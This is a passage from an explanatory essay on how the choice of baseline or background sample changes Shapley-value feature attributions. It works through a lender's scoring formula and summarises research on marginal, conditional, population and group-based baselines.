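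Koenen and Wright tested how much such choices matter by training neural networks on simulated data with known effects. They used 12 features, repeated each simulation 200 times, and measured how closely each feature's attributions tracked its true effects across cases. When the data weren't standardized, methods with a zero baseline did worse and became less stable as the effects became more complex. For methods that let the user choose a baseline, using the mean fixed this. They conclude that different baselines are the main reason popular methods disagree.

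The simulations measured accuracy by correlation, however, which ignores any constant difference between two sets of scores. In the lender's formula, every applicant's income scores 60 points lower against the average than against zero. Both sets of scores would therefore correlate perfectly with the true effect of income, even though the refused applicant's income appears to have helped when compared with zero and hurt when compared with the average. So the simulations are good evidence that a badly placed zero makes attributions less accurate in complex models, but they can't show which reference is right for an applicant.

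### Problems with the average

An average baseline avoids many of these problems, but the average of a group may not resemble anyone in it. Chen and colleagues note that the mean of a gender feature can be half female and half male, a value that never occurs in their data. Averaging numbered categories can be worse, because the result can be a valid category that nobody in the group belongs to. If a database records employees as 1, self-employed people as 2 and retired people as 3, the average of a group that is half employees and half retired people is 2, the code for self-employed.

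In a weighted sum, a fractional baseline can still give sensible attributions. Suppose the lender gives 10 points for owning a home and 60 percent of applicants own one, so the baseline is 0.6. The attribution is then 10 × (1 − 0.6) = +4 points for owners and 10 × (0 − 0.6) = −6 for renters. If 90 percent of applicants owned homes, owners would get +1 and renters −9. The rarer status gets the attribution with the larger magnitude, much as one would expect if the baseline were a statistical norm.

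This does not hold for a model made of decision trees, which might treat any value above 0.5 as "owner". If 60 percent of applicants are owners, the baseline of 0.6 counts as an owner, so owners get 0 and renters get −10. If the share of owners fell to 40 percent, the baseline would count as a renter, so owners would get +10 and renters 0. In models like this, the prediction for the average applicant can also differ from the average prediction across all applicants.

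Even for income, "average" is ambiguous. Suppose the lender has five applicants, who earn 30,000, 35,000, 40,000, 45,000 and 150,000 dollars. Their mean income is 60,000, but four of the five earn less than that. The median, or middle income, is 40,000. The refused applicant also earns 40,000, so with the median as the baseline, income's attribution is 0 instead of −20. If the other baseline values stay the same, the main reason for the low score is now the short credit history, at −12. The baseline applicant's score also falls from 109 to 89, low enough to be refused. So a lender could truthfully say that its average applicant gets a loan, even if an applicant with a typical income doesn't.

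Recoding can also change what the mean baseline represents. Changing the units or the zero point, as with "years short of 20", has no such effect, but taking logarithms does. Many databases store the logarithm of income so that a few huge values don't dominate. The mean of these five logarithms corresponds to an income of about 49,000 dollars. If the model converts the logarithm back into dollars before scoring, its predictions don't change, but the refused applicant's income now scores about −9 instead of −20. The median avoids this problem when the number of applicants is odd, because taking logarithms doesn't change which applicant is in the middle.

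It isn't obvious which average is best for real credit data, or whether any is good enough. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) found that, on a set of German credit records, zero and mean baselines usually gave results that conflicted with those of the other methods it compared.

The average baseline's most worrying fault is that it hides common disadvantages. Another applicant earns 50,000 dollars and matches the average applicant in everything else, including the one late payment. This applicant's score is 100 + 50 − 60 − 15 + 24 = 99, so the lender refuses the loan. Against the average applicant, income gets an attribution of −10 and everything else gets 0, so income looks like the only reason for the refusal. But without the late payment, this applicant would have scored 114 and got the loan.

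Here the average baseline reflects the statistical norm but not the prescriptive one. A zero baseline would work better for late payments but worse for income.

A developer doesn't have to treat every feature the same way, however. A baseline could have no late payments and average values for everything else. That baseline applicant scores 124, and compared with it, the applicant who earns 50,000 dollars gets −10 for income and −15 for the late payment. This baseline combines what is usual with what ought to be, as people's own idea of normality seems to do, but someone has to decide which standard applies to each feature.

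## Baselines sampled from a population

For the lender's five applicants, who earned 30,000, 35,000, 40,000, 45,000 and 150,000 dollars, whether income seemed to have held the refused applicant back depended on whether the baseline was the mean or the median. A developer can avoid choosing between them by comparing the refused applicant with all five people. Chen and colleagues prefer methods that sample from a population partly because they avoid the need to choose one fixed baseline. The developer still has to choose the population and a way of mixing its members' values with the applicant's.

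### How SHAP fills in absent features

The best-known method of this kind is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Computing Shapley values requires a prediction for every possible subset of features, with the other features absent.

Take the case where only income is present. A common version, KernelSHAP, goes through the background sample and gives each person the refused applicant's income of 40,000 dollars, leaving their debt ratio, late payments and credit history alone. It runs the model on these hybrid applicants and averages the scores. It then does the same for other sets of features. In symbols, if the background sample has $m$ members, the value of a set $S$ of present features is

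$$v(S)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} f\left(z_S^{(k)}\right)$$

where $z_S^{(k)}$ has the applicant's values for the features in $S$ and member $k$'s values for the rest.

Merrick and Taly's result that these scores equal the average of the scores against each member separately is their Proposition 1, and its proof is short. A Shapley value averages the change in $v$ over all orders of switching the features, so putting in the definition of $v$ gives

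$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k}\left[f\left(z^{(k)}_{P\cup\{i\}}\right)-f\left(z^{(k)}_{P}\right)\right]=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k}\left\{\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[f\left(z^{(k)}_{P\cup\{i\}}\right)-f\left(z^{(k)}_{P}\right)\right]\right\}$$

The two sides differ only in whether we average over members or orders first, which makes no difference to a finite sum. The expression in curly brackets is the Shapley value with member $k$ as the only baseline. If the baselines come from a probability distribution instead of a finite sample, the average becomes an expected value, which gives more common cases more weight.

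The refused applicant's income scores +10, +5, 0, −5 and −110 against the five applicants. The average is −20, which is also its score against their mean income. The two baselines always give the same score when the model is a weighted sum, because the average of $w_i(x_i-r_i)$ over the references is $w_i$ times the difference between $x_i$ and the average $r_i$. Only the separate scores show that income helped in two comparisons and hurt in two, and that the average would be +2.5 without the richest applicant.

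For other models, the prediction for the average input can differ from the average prediction. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a model that multiplies two features, in a population where half the cases are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). The predictions are 0 and 1, so they average 0.5. The average input is (0.5, 0.5), for which the model predicts 0.25. When the explained input is (1, 1), the attributions therefore sum to 0.5 with the population-sampled baseline and 0.75 with the average baseline, so each feature gets 0.25 in the first case and 0.375 in the second.

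Developers often shrink the background sample to save computing time. They may draw 100 cases at random, which can make the scores change from one draw to the next. Or they may replace the sample with the centres of a few clusters. Each centre is the average of the cases in its cluster, so using a single cluster gives the average baseline. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that explanations based on cluster centres don't necessarily approximate the same quantity as explanations based on a random draw.

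### A hiring rule that needs two things

Merrick and Taly illustrate the effect of the population with a moving company's hiring software. The software uses two features, whether an applicant is male and whether the applicant is a good lifter. Of the applicants, 50 percent are men who are good lifters, 40 percent are men who aren't, and the remaining 10 percent are women, none of whom are good lifters.

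Suppose the software recommends only men who are good lifters, giving them a 1 and everyone else a 0. To explain why it recommended one such man, Proposition 1 requires just four comparisons:

| Reference applicant | Share of applicants | Score for being male | Score for lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, not a good lifter | 10% | ½ | ½ |
| Woman, good lifter | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Man, not a good lifter | 40% | 0 | 1 |
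| Man, good lifter | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Under KernelSHAP, being male gets 0.1 × ½ = 0.050, and lifting gets 0.1 × ½ + 0.4 × 1 = 0.450. These add up to 0.5, the difference between the recommendation for this man (1) and the average recommendation (0.5). So lifting gets nine times as much credit as being male, even though the rule treats the two features the same and the man has both.

The imbalance disappears if all four kinds of applicant count equally. Each feature then gets ¼ × ½ + ¼ × 1 = 0.375. This is uniform sampling, which treats every possible value as equally likely.

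Merrick and Taly also try a simpler rule that recommends every man and ignores lifting. They compare four ways of filling in absent features:

| Method | Men-only rule: male | Men-only rule: lifting | Men-who-lift rule: male | Men-who-lift rule: lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cases from the population (KernelSHAP) | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| Each feature separately from the population (QII) | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
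| Uniform (IME) | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Only cases that match the present features (SHAP as first defined) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.472 |

QII's scores differ slightly from KernelSHAP's because drawing sex and lifting separately creates some women who are good lifters. Only the bottom row gives lifting half the credit, even though the rule ignores lifting.

Merrick and Taly find the split between 0.050 and 0.450 counterintuitive and object that such methods give too little credit to features with common values. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend a similar imbalance. In their example, the model adds two features that can each be 1 or 2. If the first feature is 2 in nine cases out of ten and the second is 2 in only one out of ten, then an input of (2, 2) gets 0.1 for the first feature and 0.9 for the second. They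 find this sensible because the second value is further from its average, so it does more to explain why the prediction is unusual.

If a baseline is a standard of normality, Janzing and colleagues are right to give more credit to the rarer of two jointly needed causes. Nine in ten of the moving company's applicants are men, but only half are good lifters, so being male is the more normal condition, like the oxygen in a fire. Experiments would be needed to show whether people assign credit the same way.

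But here the "oxygen" is sex discrimination, and it barely appears in the explanation of this man's success. Now suppose the first woman who is a good lifter applies, and the software rejects her. Compared with the men who aren't good lifters, being female scores −½ and lifting +½. Compared with the men who are, being female scores −1 and lifting 0. Compared with the other women, both score 0. Her total for sex is therefore 0.4 × (−½) + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.70, and her total for lifting is +0.20. With the same background sample, the rule is almost hidden in the explanations given to people it favours, but it is the main reason given to someone it harms. An auditor who read only the explanations for successful applicants could easily miss the discrimination.

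### What the average hides

In another of Merrick and Taly's examples, a model predicts how many bicycles people will rent in a given hour. For 9 p.m. on 8 May 2012 it predicted 210 rentals, compared with an average prediction of 151. The hour of the day had the largest attribution, in absolute value, in over 60 percent of the individual comparisons. But its average attribution was only 3, compared with 47 for temperature, so it looks almost irrelevant in the averages.

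To find out why, Merrick and Taly sorted the references into five clusters with similar attributions:

| Share of references | Average prediction for the references | Average attribution to the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 27.6% | 28 | +140 |
| 32.5% | 131 | +31 |
| 16.5% | 128 | −57 |
| 12.9% | 309 | −86 |
| 10.5% | 375 | −247 |

The references with 28 rentals are presumably mostly night hours, and those with 375 are probably rush hours. Nine in the evening is busier than the night hours and quieter than the rush hours, so the large positive and negative attributions cancel. A small average can therefore mean that a feature hardly matters to the model, or that it matters a lot and this case has a middling value. Someone who asks why there were 210 rentals probably has a particular comparison in mind, such as the same evening a week earlier, and averaging over all hours makes a different comparison.

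In Merrick and Taly's third example, a model estimates the probability that an adult earns more than $50,000 a year, and it gave a low score to a person with a lot of education. With uniform sampling, capital gains received an attribution of −0.79, and no other feature's attribution exceeded 0.04 in magnitude. But this person had no capital gains, and neither did over 90 percent of the people in the data. Uniform sampling draws values at random from a feature's whole range, so it almost never produces exactly zero. Nearly every reference person therefore had capital gains, and having none, though ordinary, became the explanation for the low score. Uniform sampling gave an even-handed answer in the movers example, but the standard it sets reflects neither what usually happens nor what ought to happen.

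Sampling references from the actual population reduces the score for capital gains to −0.03. That is more reasonable, but the average also hides some patterns. More than half of the references (55.3 percent) got low predictions like this person's, and comparing the person with them attributes almost nothing to any feature. Compared with a cluster of 2.1 percent of the references, education gets −0.47, although its average over all references is −0.01. Merrick and Taly recommend checking the spread before relying on an average.

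The population also determines the total that the attributions add up to. Pliatsika proves in *We need to explain our explanations* that the totals of two explanations of the same prediction differ by the difference between the average predictions of their background samples. In the income example, those averages are 0.24 for the real population and 0.82 for the uniform one, so the totals differ by 0.58.

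### Marginal and conditional sampling

KernelSHAP fills in absent features differently from SHAP's original definition. Lundberg and Lee defined the value of a set of present features as the average prediction among cases that share the explained input's values for those features. This is hard to compute, so they simplified it by assuming that the features are independent, which leads to KernelSHAP's hybrids. If they also assumed that the model was linear, they could fill in averages instead. They thus used population-sampled and average baselines to make the computation easier. According to *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for computing the original version, researchers now often call KernelSHAP's version marginal and the original one conditional.

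Under the rule that recommends every man, conditional sampling credits lifting even though the model ignores it. Before we know anything about an applicant, the average recommendation is 0.9. Once we learn that the applicant is a good lifter, it rises to 1, because all the good lifters are men. So lifting gets 0.1 if it comes first. If sex comes first, the average is already 1 and lifting adds nothing. Lifting's Shapley value is the average of 0.1 and 0, or 0.05, and sex gets the same. This can't happen with marginal sampling, because changing a feature that the model doesn't use never changes a prediction.

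Marginal sampling applies the same standard of what is normal to everyone, namely the mix of values in the whole population. Conditional sampling adjusts that standard to what is already known about the person. A debt ratio of 35 percent may be high for the lender's applicants in general but usual for those who earn 40,000 dollars. Once the income is known, the expected debt ratio would be about 35 percent, so a conditional method would give the ratio little further blame and assign some of the blame to income instead.

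Conditional sampling more closely reflects how surprising each new fact would be, and expectation is part of what people mean by "normal". But it fits causal selection badly. For example, it can give a falling barometer credit for a storm. The barometer is good evidence that a storm is coming, but nobody who understands barometers would say that it caused the storm.

Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal sampling on similar grounds. A model's inputs cause its output, regardless of what causes what in the outside world. To find an input's effect, we should set it to a value and leave the other inputs as they would otherwise be, as marginal sampling does. Conditional sampling also changes the likely values of the other inputs, which mixes in their effects. In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld (2024) also uses causal arguments to conclude that the marginal approach is better.

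The main objection to marginal sampling is that it can give the model data describing impossible people. In *RelShap*, Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) describe a refused loan applicant aged 35 whose record also includes a "life stage" determined entirely by age. KernelSHAP combined this applicant's age with the life stage of a 63-year-old, producing a 35-year-old in the "older" group. Life stage then ranked as the main reason for the refusal, with a score of +0.2299 (positive scores here push towards refusal). When they allowed only possible combinations, its score fell to zero and age ranked first.

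That is probably a better explanation for the applicant, who has one age and not two separate problems. But the model does use life stage, since otherwise marginal sampling would have given it zero. A developer looking for mistakes in the model would want to know this.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) conclude in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice should depend on the purpose. They favour marginal sampling for explaining a loan decision, and they tested it on loans from a peer-to-peer lending site. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, set up to ten of them to their averages in that order, and recorded how far the predicted risk of default fell. It fell much further with the marginal ranking, but the test was almost bound to produce that result. Their kind of model is a weighted sum on the log-odds scale, so a feature's marginal score is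 exactly the change in log odds from setting that feature to its average.

Their case for conditional sampling uses real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional sampling found more of the 40 than marginal sampling did, because the model relied on a few genes from groups that vary together and conditional sampling spread the credit over the whole group. When they trained a model that itself spread weight over related genes, marginal sampling also found more of the 40. This evidence concerns learning about the world, which is a different task from explaining a model's decision.

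The same spreading of credit may help with fairness. In another test, their model predicted deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index (BMI). Conditional sampling still gave BMI some importance because BMI is related to the features the model did use. They suggest that this could reveal when a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers left out. An auditor might need this information for a feature such as race, but it would mislead someone who took the score as proof that the model uses race directly.

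Conditional sampling also needs enough matching cases. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if nobody else in the data shares any of an applicant's exact values, the applicant is the only matching case as soon as one feature is present. Whichever feature comes first then gets the entire gap, so averaging over all the orders gives every feature an equal share. In the loan example, where the gap from the average is −42, all four features would get −10.5 regardless of their weights. Counting near matches helps, but Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear way to decide how close a match must be.

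### Attempts to find a less arbitrary reference

Since the average prediction may have no special meaning for the decision, researchers have proposed several references that they hope are less arbitrary.

*A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* places the baseline on the decision boundary, where the prediction equals the threshold between the two decisions. For the lender, this is an applicant who scores 105. Many possible applicants have that score, so the paper adds a rule for choosing among them. The rule starts with the worst value of every feature and improves all the features together, keeping them at the same percentile of the population, until the score reaches 105.

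Suppose that the lender's applicants have incomes spread evenly from 20,000 to 100,000 dollars, debt ratios from 10 to 50 percent, zero to two late payments, and up to 16 years of credit history. Treating late payments as a continuous quantity, the search stops 48.3 percent of the way up. The baseline applicant earns about 58,700 dollars, has a debt ratio of 30.7 percent, has made 1.03 late payments and has 7.7 years of credit history. Here are the refused applicant's attributions, rounded, with the average applicant for comparison. The last column looks ahead to another proposal, which compares the applicant with similar people who got loans:

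| | Average applicant | Decision boundary | Similar approved applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −20 | −18.7 | −5 |
| Debt ratio | −10 | −8.7 | −20 |
| Late payments | 0 | +0.5 | −15 |
| Years of history | −12 | −11.2 | −6 |
| Baseline's score | 109 | 105 | 113 |
| Total | −42 | −38 | −46 |

The decision-boundary column explains the 38 points by which the applicant missed the pass mark, a total that is easy to understand. The column's norm combines a score level imposed by the lender with feature values that depend on what is usual in the population. The rule for choosing among applicants who score 105 is the weak point. Real borderline applicants are often strong in one respect and weak in another, and it isn't clear why someone equally good at everything should represent them. The proof that such a baseline exists also assumes continuous features, a limit that shows up in the fractional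 late payment.

The paper tested the idea on simulated data and on records of credit card defaults. One test replaced the features that each method ranked highest, retrained the model, and measured how much accuracy it lost. The decision-boundary baseline did best on the credit card data and sampling from the population did best on the simulated data, so neither was clearly better at ranking features. The computation the method requires grows exponentially with the number of layers in a neural network, and the paper leaves open how to use it for models that predict a quantity instead of sorting cases into two classes.

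Albini, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, prefer a baseline of real people to a constructed person. For a refused applicant, their background sample is the 100 most similar approved applicants in the training data. They object to using the full training set because it includes other refused applicants, and to sampling from all approved applicants because some may have little in common with this one.

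The right-hand column of the table assumes that similar approved applicants average 45,000 dollars in income, a debt ratio of 25 percent, no late payments and six years of history. Income now matters least, and debt and the late payment matter most. The norm is what usually gets approved among people like this applicant. It changes from person to person, much as Kahneman and Miller thought that people form a new norm for each event. But the explanation will omit any disadvantage that the applicant shares with these similar people. For example, an applicant from a low-income group may learn little about how much the lender rewards high incomes.

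The evidence for this method comes from simulated users. Albini and colleagues assumed that people would change only the few features with the most harmful scores, and measured how big a change would reverse the decision. On two sets of loan data and one on wine quality, their method beat three alternatives, whose baselines were the whole training set, all cases with the opposite label, and all cases with the opposite prediction. They don't claim to know how real people would respond. Their method also told each simulated user which way to change a feature based on similar cases, while the alternatives used one general direction for everyone, so some of the improvement may have come from this advice rather than the attributions.

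In *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (July 2026), Hentschel proposed using real cases whose predictions are close to the average prediction as baselines. The features of these cases need not be average. In one of Hentschel's examples, the model is $(x_1-1)^2+x_2$, and both features have mean 0 and variance 1. At the average input, (0, 0), the model predicts 1, but the average prediction is 2 because the squared term averages 2. Using the average input as the baseline therefore explains how far a prediction is from 1, when the goal was to explain how far it is from 2.

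Hentschel selected 101 cases with predictions close to 2. Their predictions averaged 2.00, compared with 2.17 for a random sample of 100 cases. Because the selection isn't random, repeating it on the same model and data gives the same explanations. It also avoids constructing a reference on the boundary, which in this example lies in a region with very few real cases.

The norm here is a normal prediction, which can conflict with a normal feature value. A case with $x_1=0$ needs $x_2=1$ to reach a prediction of 2, so the selected cases tend to have high values of $x_2$, averaging about 0.56. A case with $x_2=0$, the most ordinary value, therefore gets an attribution of about −0.56 for that feature. This is a problem for the claim that attributions ignore whatever is normal. The claim holds reliably only when the cases with normal predictions also have normal features.

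Hentschel acknowledges that there may be few cases near the average prediction. This is likely if a model gives most applicants a probability close to 0 or 1. The hybrids can also still be unrealistic, because the method changes who is in the background sample but not how SHAP mixes their values with the applicant's. Hentschel also allows other prediction levels, such as a decision threshold, so someone still has to choose which level to compare the applicant with.

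This also wouldn't necessarily stop attributions from cancelling. In the bike-rental example, the hour's attributions were +31 and −57 in the two clusters whose average predictions were closest to the overall average of 151. Weighted by cluster size, these average about +1. This is only a rough check, because Merrick and Taly clustered by attribution, not prediction, but it suggests that the hour of the day would still look unimportant.

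## Baselines drawn from a particular group

A developer can also limit the background sample to part of the population. They can select people by outcome, such as only applicants the lender approved, or by personal characteristics, such as only people of the same age, sex, origin or occupation as the applicant. Approved applicants show a rejected applicant what successful applications look like, whereas people of the same age may mostly have been rejected too.

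### The refusal compared with two groups

Suppose that the refused applicant is 24 years old. Here are the attributions against the averages of the lender's approved applicants and of its other applicants under 25. (Sampling each group's members would give the same scores, since the formula is a weighted sum.)

| | Refused applicant | Approved average | Attribution against approved | Under-25 average | Attribution against under-25s |
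|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 40 | 62 | −22 | 42 | −2 |
| Debt ratio | 35 | 27 | −16 | 33 | −4 |
| Late payments | 1 | 0 | −15 | 0 | −15 |
| Years of history | 4 | 14 | −30 | 4 | 0 |
| Score, and sum of attributions | 67 | 150 | −83 | 88 | −21 |

When the baseline is approved applicants, the main reason for the low score is the short credit history. When it is other young applicants, the main reason is the late payment, and credit history doesn't matter. The main reason was debt with the zero baseline and income with the average applicant as the baseline, so each of the four features is the main reason for the same refusal under one of the four baselines.

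The average applicant under 25 scores 88, which is also below the pass mark of 105. The last column therefore explains why this applicant scored 21 points less than a typical young applicant. It doesn't explain why the lender refused this applicant and approved others. If another 24-year-old matched the under-25 average exactly, the lender would refuse the loan and every feature would get an attribution of 0.

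A baseline of approved applicants has the opposite problem. Their average score is 45 points above the pass mark, so the attributions explain a gap of 83 points, even though the applicant needed only 38 more to pass and could have done so without 14 years of credit history.

Researchers who work on credit models use approved applicants as references. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that finds the reasons for a refusal by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) uses real applicants from the band of passing scores as references. It tests two ways of choosing them and notes that neither follows from the Shapley calculation.

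### A refusal at Lending Club

Merrick and Taly made this comparison with a model trained on data from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lending site. The model estimates the probability that a borrower will default, so positive attributions count against the applicant. They picked a high-income borrower whose refusal seemed counterintuitive. The model estimated this person's risk of default at 0.28.

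| | Against all applicants | Against accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk in the background sample | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |

When the baseline is all applicants, credit score, income and debt appear to have had nothing to do with the refusal, but they account for 0.07 of the 0.23 gap when the baseline is accepted applicants. These differences are much larger than the sampling error, which was below 0.001. Recently opened accounts were the main reason for the refusal with both baselines.

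The zeros arise partly because opposite effects cancel out, as they did for the hour of the day in the bike-rental example. When Merrick and Taly sorted all the applicants into five clusters, the debt ratio's average attribution ranged from −0.06 in one cluster to +0.04 in another. But they chose this one borrower because the refusal looked odd, so the example can't show how often changing the group reveals hidden reasons.

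The accepted applicants were a small minority, 15 percent according to the main text and 20 percent according to an appendix. If they set a standard of normality here, it is closer to a prescriptive norm, since they meet the lender's requirements. It isn't a statistical norm, because most applicants were refused.

### Splitting a departure in two

A person can differ from the population because they are unusual for their group, because their group is unusual, or both. For a weighted sum, we can separate the two exactly. Let $x_i$ be the person's value for a feature, $g_i$ the average in their group, $m_i$ the average in the whole population and $w_i$ the feature's weight. Adding and subtracting $g_i$ gives

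$$w_i(x_i-m_i)=w_i(x_i-g_i)+w_i(g_i-m_i)$$

The left side is the attribution against everyone. The first term on the right is the attribution against the person's own group, and the second is the attribution that the group's average member would get against everyone. For the refused applicant, this gives:

| | Against everyone | Against under-25s | Under-25s against everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −20 | −2 | −18 |
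| Debt ratio | −10 | −4 | −6 |
| Late payments | 0 | −15 | +15 |
| Years of history | −12 | 0 | −12 |
| Total | −42 | −21 | −21 |

Income lowers the applicant's score by 20 points when the baseline is all applicants, but 18 of those points come from young applicants earning less. A baseline drawn from young applicants alone hides these 18 points. The applicant would read that income made almost no difference, although the lender's formula subtracts a point from young people's scores for every thousand dollars they earn below the average.

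A whole-population baseline can also hide differences. This applicant has a worse payment record than other young people, but young people have a better record than applicants in general. These two effects cancel, so the late payment scores 0 against the whole population.

For models that aren't weighted sums, the totals still split this way, but the attributions to individual features may not. Suppose a model multiplies two features, the input is (2, 2), the group's average is (1, 0) and the population's average is (0, 0). Each feature gets 2 against the population's average. Against the group's average, the first gets 1 and the second gets 3. The group's average gets 0 for both features against the population's average, so the first feature's parts add up to 1 instead of 2.

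### How a majority becomes the norm

The size of a group affects how unusual its members look. Suppose that 20 percent of the lender's applicants are under 25. These applicants average four years of credit history and the older ones average nine, so the average for all applicants is eight. The five-year difference between the groups is worth 15 points. When the baseline is the average for all applicants, a typical young applicant gets −12 points for credit history and a typical older one gets +3.

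If a minority makes up a share $p$ of the population, its typical member gets $(1-p)$ of the difference between the groups, and a typical member of the majority gets the remaining $p$, with the opposite sign. The smaller the minority, the more its ordinary traits look like departures from the baseline. If the baseline includes only the majority, a typical minority member gets the whole difference, so a typical young applicant gets −15 for credit history and a typical older one gets 0.

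This resembles Kahneman and Miller's default driver, whose age and sex nobody cites as an explanation. Only experiments can show which group people treat as the norm in a given case.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, also worry that a single baseline for everyone can misrepresent what is typical of each group. They use integrated gradients to explain each person's prediction once for each protected group. The baseline is the average of the group's members who had the same actual outcome as the person, such as repaying a loan. They take differences between a person's explanations as a sign that the model's decision process differs between groups, and they train the model to reduce these differences.

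A gap between attributions computed against different groups doesn't mean that the model has a separate standard for each group. The refused applicant's income gets −2 against the average young applicant and −24.5 against the average older one, yet the lender applies the same formula to everyone. In a weighted sum, the gap is the feature's weight times the difference between the groups' averages, so it measures how much the model relies on features that differ between the groups. (Popoola and Sheppard compare people with the same actual outcome and rescale the attributions, which changes the numbers but doesn't remove this dependence.) There may be good reasons to reduce the model's reliance on such features.

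### Own-group baselines in medicine

In *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022) trained a neural network to predict whether people in a US health survey would die within 15 years, then explained its prediction for a 74-year-old man. His age and sex were prominent when the baseline was the general population. When the baseline was other older men, sex no longer mattered, age mattered less and physical activity mattered much more. They argue that an epidemiologist would be unlikely to compare a man of 74 with the general population.

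They recommend forming groups by meaningful traits that people can't change, such as age and sex. This lowers the scores of those traits and makes features that a patient might be able to change more prominent. In a test, they replaced features with the average values for older men and measured the effect on the predictions. Attributions that used older men as the baseline identified the influential features much better than attributions that used everyone. But the test also used older men as its reference group, so it mainly confirms that the first set of attributions identifies which features matter relative to older men.

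Studies of ageing now use such baselines. *Explainable machine learning framework to predict personalized physiological aging* explains each person's results relative to others of the same age. *A sex-adjusted 7-biomarker clinical aging clock for translational preventative medicine* also matches people by age, to within about two years, but includes only healthy people in the background sample. Because many disorders are common in old age, an 80-year-old with one of them may look normal compared with everyone of that age, but not compared with only the healthy ones. The healthy-only baseline combines what is usual at 80 with a standard of how a body should work.

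### Letting the person who asks choose

Watson (2021), in *Rational Shapley Values*, rejects the idea that a prediction has one best explanation regardless of who wants it. Watson's method restricts the background sample to cases that are relevant to the person asking. That person specifies which outcome to compare with, which features to hold fixed or keep within a range, and how the other features may vary. If several samples are possible, the method prefers the one that promises the person the greatest benefit. The reward from a reference case $z$ is

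$$r(z)=\mathbb{E}\left[u(a^*,h)\mid\phi(z)\right]$$

where $\phi(z)$ is the set of attributions against $z$, $h$ is whatever the person is uncertain about, $u$ is the benefit to them and $a^*$ is the action that looks best once they have seen the attributions. The method compares the average reward across samples.

One of Watson's examples is Ruth, an invented applicant in a real set of German credit records. The model gives her a 0.73 probability of success, just below the approval threshold of 0.74. The average for all applicants is 0.70. Attributions that use all applicants as the baseline would explain why Ruth scored slightly above average, but she wants to know why she was refused.

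Watson instead compares her with successful applicants who share her demographic characteristics. The length of her requested loan, about double their average, now gets −0.115 on the log-odds scale. This is useful to Ruth because she could ask for a shorter loan. But her age gets an even lower value, −0.168, although the comparison was supposed to be with people like her.

In another example, two diabetes patients, Bert and Ernie, have identical medical records. Bert can't imagine living without bread and pasta, and Ernie doesn't want to give up meat. Watson assumes that a low-fat diet is slightly better for losing weight, while a low-carbohydrate diet also lowers blood pressure. Watson uses a different background sample for each man, and each gets an explanation that supports the diet he prefers. Body mass index scores 94.9 and blood pressure 29.2 in Bert's explanation, compared with 42.6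 and 66.9 in Ernie's.

The same things are normal for Bert and Ernie, and their baselines differ only because they want different things. This supports Lipton's view that a comparison can be useful without being normal.

Watson considers the objection that people could search for a comparison that gives the result they want. One reply is that very few cases, or none, may fit what they specify. If there are few, the results will be unstable, and a proper statistical test should reveal this. Another reply is that people will disagree about the right comparison, so they should all state which one they used. That is good advice, but in a large dataset a determined person could probably still find a convenient group with plenty of members.

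The reward formula makes this problem worse. Watson imagines a young Black defendant deciding whether to sue the makers of COMPAS, a tool that some US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Suing is worth 5 to him if the tool is biased and −1 if it isn't. If he thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, he expects to gain 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2. If an explanation raises his confidence that the tool is biased to 70 percent, he expects to gain 3.2. The method therefore gives that explanation a higher score, even if the tool is perfectly fair. A better formula would score explanations by the results they actually lead to rather than the results people expect.

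The example is based on a real comparison by Watson, who trained an imitation of COMPAS, because COMPAS is proprietary, and included race as a feature. Watson then compared high-risk defendants with 356 others aged 33 or under who had a prior offence but whose predicted risk was in the lower half. The gap between Black and white defendants' attributions for race was significantly larger when the baseline was this group than when it was everyone. This shows that a well-chosen group can make a pattern easier to see, although the pattern is in the imitation and may not be in COMPAS itself.

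### Starting with everyone and narrowing down

Mase, Owen and Seiler (2019), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, propose a method that doesn't require choosing one group in advance. Their method, cohort Shapley, starts with everyone in the data and narrows the comparison to people who are increasingly similar to the person in question. For a set of features $S$, the cohort $C_S$ contains everyone who is similar to that person on all of them. The value of the set is the cohort's average prediction:

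$$v(S)=\frac{1}{|C_S|}\sum_{k\in C_S}f\left(x^{(k)}\right)$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the input for cohort member $k$. The features' scores are the Shapley values for this $v$.

Suppose the lender's records include age, although its formula doesn't use it. If the cohort is narrowed by age first, it shrinks from all applicants, whose average score is 109, to those under 25, whose average is 88. Age gets −21, which is the group difference that doesn't show up when the baseline is applicants under 25. If age comes last, everyone left in the cohort has a similar income, debt ratio, payment record and credit history, and so a similar score. Narrowing by age then changes the average score little. Age's final attribution is an average over all possible orders.

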